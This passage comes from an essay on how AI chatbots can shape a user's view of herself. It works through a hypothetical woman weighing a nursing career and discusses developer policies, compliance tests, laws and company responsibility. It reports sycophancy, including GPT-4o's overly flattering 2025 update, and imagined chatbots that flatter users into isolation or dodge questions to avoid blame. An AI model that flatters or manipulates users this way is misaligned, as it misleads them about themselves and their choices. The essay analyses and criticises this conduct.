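This tells Maya where to find better evidence without interpreting her life. There are good reasons for that restraint. The chatbot has only her own account, and people can give a machine's judgment too much weight, as one man did in the values study. A mistaken judgment could also reach many people. If a model has learned to describe women as naturally caring, it may repeat this to every woman who asks, whereas a prejudiced relative influences only his own family.

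But Maya has given the chatbot some relevant evidence, and a friend who had heard about all twelve Saturdays would have an opinion. Declining to offer one can be a way of avoiding blame, and it can also affect what she does. If she already doubts herself, she may take the reply as a polite no and throw away the application form. She then won't become a nurse, so the reply will have made her doubt come true without describing her.

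### Asking questions

A chatbot could instead reply: "What was your worst Saturday on the ward, and how did you feel about going back? What would you regret if you stayed in the law?"

The questions prompt Maya to think about things she knows but hasn't typed, such as whether she dreaded the following Saturday, and they leave the decision to her. If she reaches an answer this way, she should be able to explain it to her husband.

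The chatbot interprets Maya's situation through its questions, even though it gives her no new information. Asking about her worst Saturday implies that going back after a bad day is important in a nurse. Asking what she would regret assumes that she would regret something. If the chatbot had asked what she would miss about the law, she might have remembered a cross-examination she enjoyed. Like the people in the Lund experiments who had to give reasons for a false answer, Maya may talk herself into whatever the questions assume, and then act on it. She is unlikely to notice, because she did most of the talking. Asking about both careers in the same terms would reduce the problem.

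A chatbot that only asks questions can also withhold something useful. If Maya has complained in six conversations that she copes badly without sleep, a friend would remind her of it. If the chatbot only asks how she feels about night shifts, she has to make the connection herself.

### Giving a candid view

A candid reply might be: "I think you probably could, but I'm going only by what you've told me. You went back the week after a patient died, which suggests distressing work doesn't put you off. You've said almost nothing about long shifts, or about taking orders from people younger than you. It might help to ask the nurse in charge how you compare with students she has trained."

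The reply informs Maya because it includes what she left out, perhaps without noticing. "Distressing work doesn't put you off" is an interpretation, since she might have gone back only because she had promised to. "You probably could" is a prediction, and remembering it might help it come true by keeping her going through a hard first term.

Unlike a refusal, this reply gives Maya something to check and argue with. If she went back only because of the promise, she can correct the chatbot and see whether its opinion changes for a good reason. The reply also directs her to someone whose evidence doesn't come from her.

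The main danger is that the chatbot is wrong and Maya believes it anyway, perhaps remembering the verdict but forgetting its limits. Li and colleagues cite research in which people's confidence moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, even when they had only observed it. A carefully chosen "probably" may therefore affect how sure Maya feels, besides indicating how sure she should be. Li and colleagues also cite studies in which criticism from AI tools that assess faces, and negative AI feedback at work, lowered people's opinions of themselves.

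Some mistakes are much easier to discover than others. Suppose 1,000 people ask a chatbot whether they could become nurses, and 600 of them could. The chatbot answers correctly for 70% of those who could and 70% of those who couldn't.

| | Could do it | Couldn't do it |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot says yes | 420 | 120 |
| Chatbot says no | 180 | 280 |

If everyone follows the chatbot's advice, 540 people enrol and 420 of them succeed. This 78% success rate makes the chatbot look more accurate than it is, because it leaves out 180 people who would have made good nurses but never apply. Neither they nor the developer finds out about the mistake. Wrongly encouraging someone can still be expensive, since Maya could lose a year's savings. But a discouraging answer should at least come with a cheap way to test it, such as an evening class in biology.

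### Playing the role she chooses

Suppose Maya tells the chatbot to be her biggest supporter. It replies: "You were made for this! Any ward would be lucky to have you. Fill in the form tonight."

Suppose a woman considering nursing asks an AI system for enthusiasm, and it replies, "You were made for this." The reply implies that she has a true self suited to nursing, but it isn't evidence of one, because she would have got the same enthusiasm whatever she was like. It could still help make the claim true if it leads her to fill in the application form.

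There may be nothing wrong with that. Maya may have thought about the decision for a year and need only the nerve to act on it. People hire coaches for the same reason, and insisting on a balanced assessment would be rather patronising. She could also choose a less comfortable role for the chatbot, such as a sceptical admissions tutor who asks why the college should give her a place, which would be good practice for the interview.

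But Ibrahim and colleagues found that people offered a choice of chatbots often choose the comfortable role. The choice can also outlast the reason for it. If the chatbot's memory saves Maya's instruction, she may still get enthusiastic replies eight months later, when she asks whether her exhaustion means she should leave the course. By then she may have forgotten the instruction and mistake the enthusiasm for a judgment. A developer could prevent this by ending the role when the conversation ends, or by having the chatbot remind her of the instruction when she asks a serious question.

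One reply can combine several of these policies. The chatbot could say candidly what it infers from how Maya spends her Saturdays, ask what she would miss about the law, and decline to guess her exam results. A developer still has to decide which policy the chatbot should follow when a user hasn't asked for any of them.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI describes its aim as "guiding—not deciding". If someone asks ChatGPT about a major personal decision, such as whether to break up with their boyfriend, it "shouldn't give you an answer" but should ask questions and help them weigh the pros and cons.

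The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, includes a similar example. A user is unsure what a change in their feelings means for a relationship. The approved reply suggests thinking back to when things began to change. The reply OpenAI rejects says the relationship must be over if the user is even asking. OpenAI objects that this answers the question for the user. The argument is also bad, because people in good relationships have doubts too, so the example doesn't show whether OpenAI would object to a candid reply backed by decent evidence.

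Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI calls forming opinions "a core part of human autonomy and personal identity". It wants the assistant to support users' explorations without trying to influence their conclusions, and it counts selective emphasis as a form of steering. A chatbot that searched Maya's history only for examples of caring would break that rule. A strict reading might also forbid telling her she could probably be a nurse. But OpenAI also wants the assistant to be willing to disagree with users and challenge their thinking, which is hard to do without influencing them. The most sensible reading is that a chatbot may give Maya reasons to change her mind but must not work towards a preferred answer.

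OpenAI has since revised the document. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the August 2026 update clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises and adds a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits. Both changes could matter to Maya, who may treat "I've always been a carer" as settled when she asks for advice. The summary in the release notes doesn't mention any change to the guidance on relationship decisions.

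Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), a statement of how the company wants Claude to think and behave, leaves more room for candour. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to tell even white lies, and it calls deliberately vague answers meant to placate people "epistemic cowardice". That description would cover a refusal meant only to avoid an awkward subject, but not one that explained what evidence was missing. The company also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, and lists "fostering independent thinking over reliance on Claude" among its aims. Its reason is that Claude talks to so many people that small nudges could make their views more alike.

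Anthropic considers reliance on Claude acceptable if it is the kind a person "would endorse on reflection." Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn to write it. As elsewhere, this endorsement test is weak because the reliance can influence whether the person endorses it. If Maya gets used to asking Claude what she is like, she may approve of the habit because she has stopped trusting her own answers. Anthropic partly addresses this by asking Claude to consider whether someone wants to improve their own abilities, and to show users who rely on it emotionally that it cares about their having other good sources of support.

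Both companies let users choose a role for the assistant, within limits. Anthropic doesn't count role-play as lying if both sides know that Claude isn't speaking for itself. If Maya had asked for a cheerleader, "You were made for this" would be honest by Anthropic's standards, and only the company's rules about her wellbeing could count against it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a user can change a model's tone just by the way she writes, but has to ask explicitly before it will depart from defaults such as truthfulness. Under that rule, Maya shouldn't get a more flattering assessment just because she sounds hopeful. Users can't switch off OpenAI's rule against language that could isolate them or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant.

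### Whether the models comply

Neither company claims that its models always follow these instructions. OpenAI calls its document a target, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. It adds that training can accidentally teach a model the wrong behaviour, can't cover every situation, and may not carry over to new situations as intended. *Claude's Constitution* comes with a similar warning.

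The best-known failure is an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, cited in *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback from users.

OpenAI has since published a broader test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short prompts that cover 225 parts of the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer from 1 to 7, and a 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. The older models were at a slight disadvantage because OpenAI had changed some of the rules after training them. GPT-5 Thinking may have had an advantage because it graded its own answers.

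These figures don't show how models answer questions like Maya's. Guo and Wolfe give no separate result for personal advice, and their test has fewer than three prompts, on average, for each part of the document. A model that failed one of three prompts about relationship decisions might be unreliable or might have failed by chance. The prompts are also simple and the conversations short, so the test would miss a chatbot that started candid and became more flattering over several months. Anthropic's stress test of its newer models measured sycophancy, not compliance with the whole constitution.

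### Changing the product

Developers could also let users adjust how agreeable a companion chatbot is, as Leuenberger proposes. A man who knows that he fishes for compliments could then choose a blunter companion while he is thinking clearly. The setting would do less for someone who doesn't realise that the chatbot is flattering him. Most people leave settings alone, so the default would matter more than the range of options. A blunter chatbot would also still know only what the user had told it, so its answers might be no more accurate.

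A chatbot could indicate when its view of someone rests only on that person's own account. A standard notice under every reply probably wouldn't help much, since labelling replies as AI-written didn't reduce their influence in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. A specific reminder, such as "I haven't heard how your colleague remembers this", might work better because it shows the user what to do next. Researchers could test this by giving people the same verdict with or without the reminder, then measuring how much they changed their minds and whether they spoke to the colleague.

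Users could also have more control over what a chatbot stores about them, unlike Yun and colleagues' participants, who didn't know at the time that they had profiles. Suppose Maya could open her profile and find "sees herself as a carer, not a fighter", along with the message it came from. She might recognise her sister's phrase and delete it. But if she finds it hard to accept criticism, she could also delete an accurate entry that says so. Reading the profile might also influence how she sees herself, since a tidy list of traits can look like something the software has discovered about her. It would help to separate what she told the chatbot from what the software inferred, and to word the inferences as guesses. OpenAI's document leaves much of this open because, according to OpenAI, it describes the model rather than the whole product, which includes features such as memory.

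Finally, developers can limit the characters a chatbot plays. A company that builds a product on Claude may give it a different name and personality, but Anthropic forbids the character from claiming to be human when someone sincerely asks, or from deceiving users in ways that could harm them. OpenAI doesn't let its assistant escalate emotional closeness on its own initiative. If a user mentions feeling lonely, it may offer to talk but shouldn't reply that it wishes it could hold them and that they are special to it. These rules mostly concern what a character claims about itself and its feelings for the user, so they would do less to stop a character that admits to being software from telling a man every evening that he is too sensitive for other people.

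### What the law covers

The closest European rule is Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the distortion seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

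Under the Act's introductory text, harm can accumulate over time, so a slow process isn't automatically exempt. But the ban concerns behaviour and decisions, so it wouldn't apply if a chatbot gradually convinced Maya that she was exceptionally perceptive and she did nothing differently. If she gave up her career because of the flattery, a regulator would still have to show that the flattery was a manipulative or deceptive technique, which could be difficult if it was an unplanned result of training on users' ratings.

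California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must make clear that it is an AI. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, including referring users to crisis services. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind the user at least every three hours to take a break and to remember that the chatbot isn't human. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law addresses some of the most serious dangers, but an operator could comply fully even if its chatbot told every user that their friends didn't deserve them.

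China's rules on human-like interaction services, which also took effect in 2026, seem to address the problem of gradual change more directly. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 barred providers from designing services to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or create addiction. It also required them to remind users that they were talking to an AI, suggest a break after two hours of continuous use, watch for signs of extreme emotion or dependence, and step in when they found them. The final text may differ in some of these details.

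Dependence develops gradually, so a provider that looked for it might notice a user who was withdrawing from other people. But a user's self-concept can also change without dependence. Maya might talk to a chatbot for ten minutes a week and still adopt its description of her. The draft's approach also requires a company to monitor users' emotions closely to judge whether they are becoming dependent, and the records could be useful to anyone who wanted to influence those users.

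None of these three laws directly regulates gradual changes in how people see themselves. Such a law would be hard to write because teachers, therapists and novelists also change people's self-concepts, often for the better. Lawmakers can more easily regulate particular practices, such as hiding a stored profile or pretending to be human.

### Whether the company is responsible

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* that a company may be morally responsible for harm even if it broke no law. The title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, whose publication in 1774 was followed by reports of suicides among young men. The paper begins with recent cases, including those of a Belgian man and an American teenager who killed themselves after talking to chatbots.

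Voinea and colleagues see talking to a chatbot as a form of make-believe. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who held that a novel works like a prop in a children's game by giving readers something to imagine. Readers can be moved by a character without believing he exists. Voinea and colleagues discuss a woman who set up ChatGPT as a boyfriend called Leo. She likewise said she didn't believe he was real, but that his effects on her life were.

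They then compare how much control makers of different kinds of fiction have. Goethe couldn't change what Werther did once a reader had bought the book, or see how the reader was reacting. A video game company can change its game after release, though players find ways around its rules. A chatbot company has less control over the story than a game company because the user helps write it. The woman chose Leo's personality, but the chatbot made up two other lovers for him. Even so, the company sets the chatbot's initial personality and can restrict what it says, update it, and monitor how people use it. Voinea and colleagues conclude that a company is morally responsible for broadly foreseeable harm, even though it can't control every sentence.

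The comparison with fiction works less well when a chatbot describes the user. Character.AI displays a warning that everything its characters say is made up, which is clear enough when a character claims to be a vampire. But if the vampire tells a user that she is braver than she thinks, the statement is about a real person and might be true. She can't tell from the warning whether to treat it as part of the story. A company therefore can't rely on a general disclaimer as much when its characters comment on users' real lives as when they talk about themselves.

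Some people regard the accusations against chatbot companies as a moral panic, or as an attempt to blame technology for every mental health problem among the young. They are right that a death after a conversation doesn't prove the conversation caused it. The cause of a gradual change in one person's self-concept is even harder to prove, but a company could measure the effect across many users.

Suppose 20% of a companion chatbot's users would come to see themselves as too sensitive for other people within a year even if they never used it, and the chatbot's default manner raises this to 21%. Among a million users, that is 10,000 extra people. But 210,000 users now see themselves this way, so any one of them could show only about a 5% chance that the chatbot was the reason, and would probably lose in court. The company could detect the effect by giving two random groups of 50,000 users different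 default settings and asking them a year later whether they see themselves this way. If it already runs experiments of that size to learn which settings keep people subscribed, it can't reasonably claim that it couldn't have foreseen this harm.
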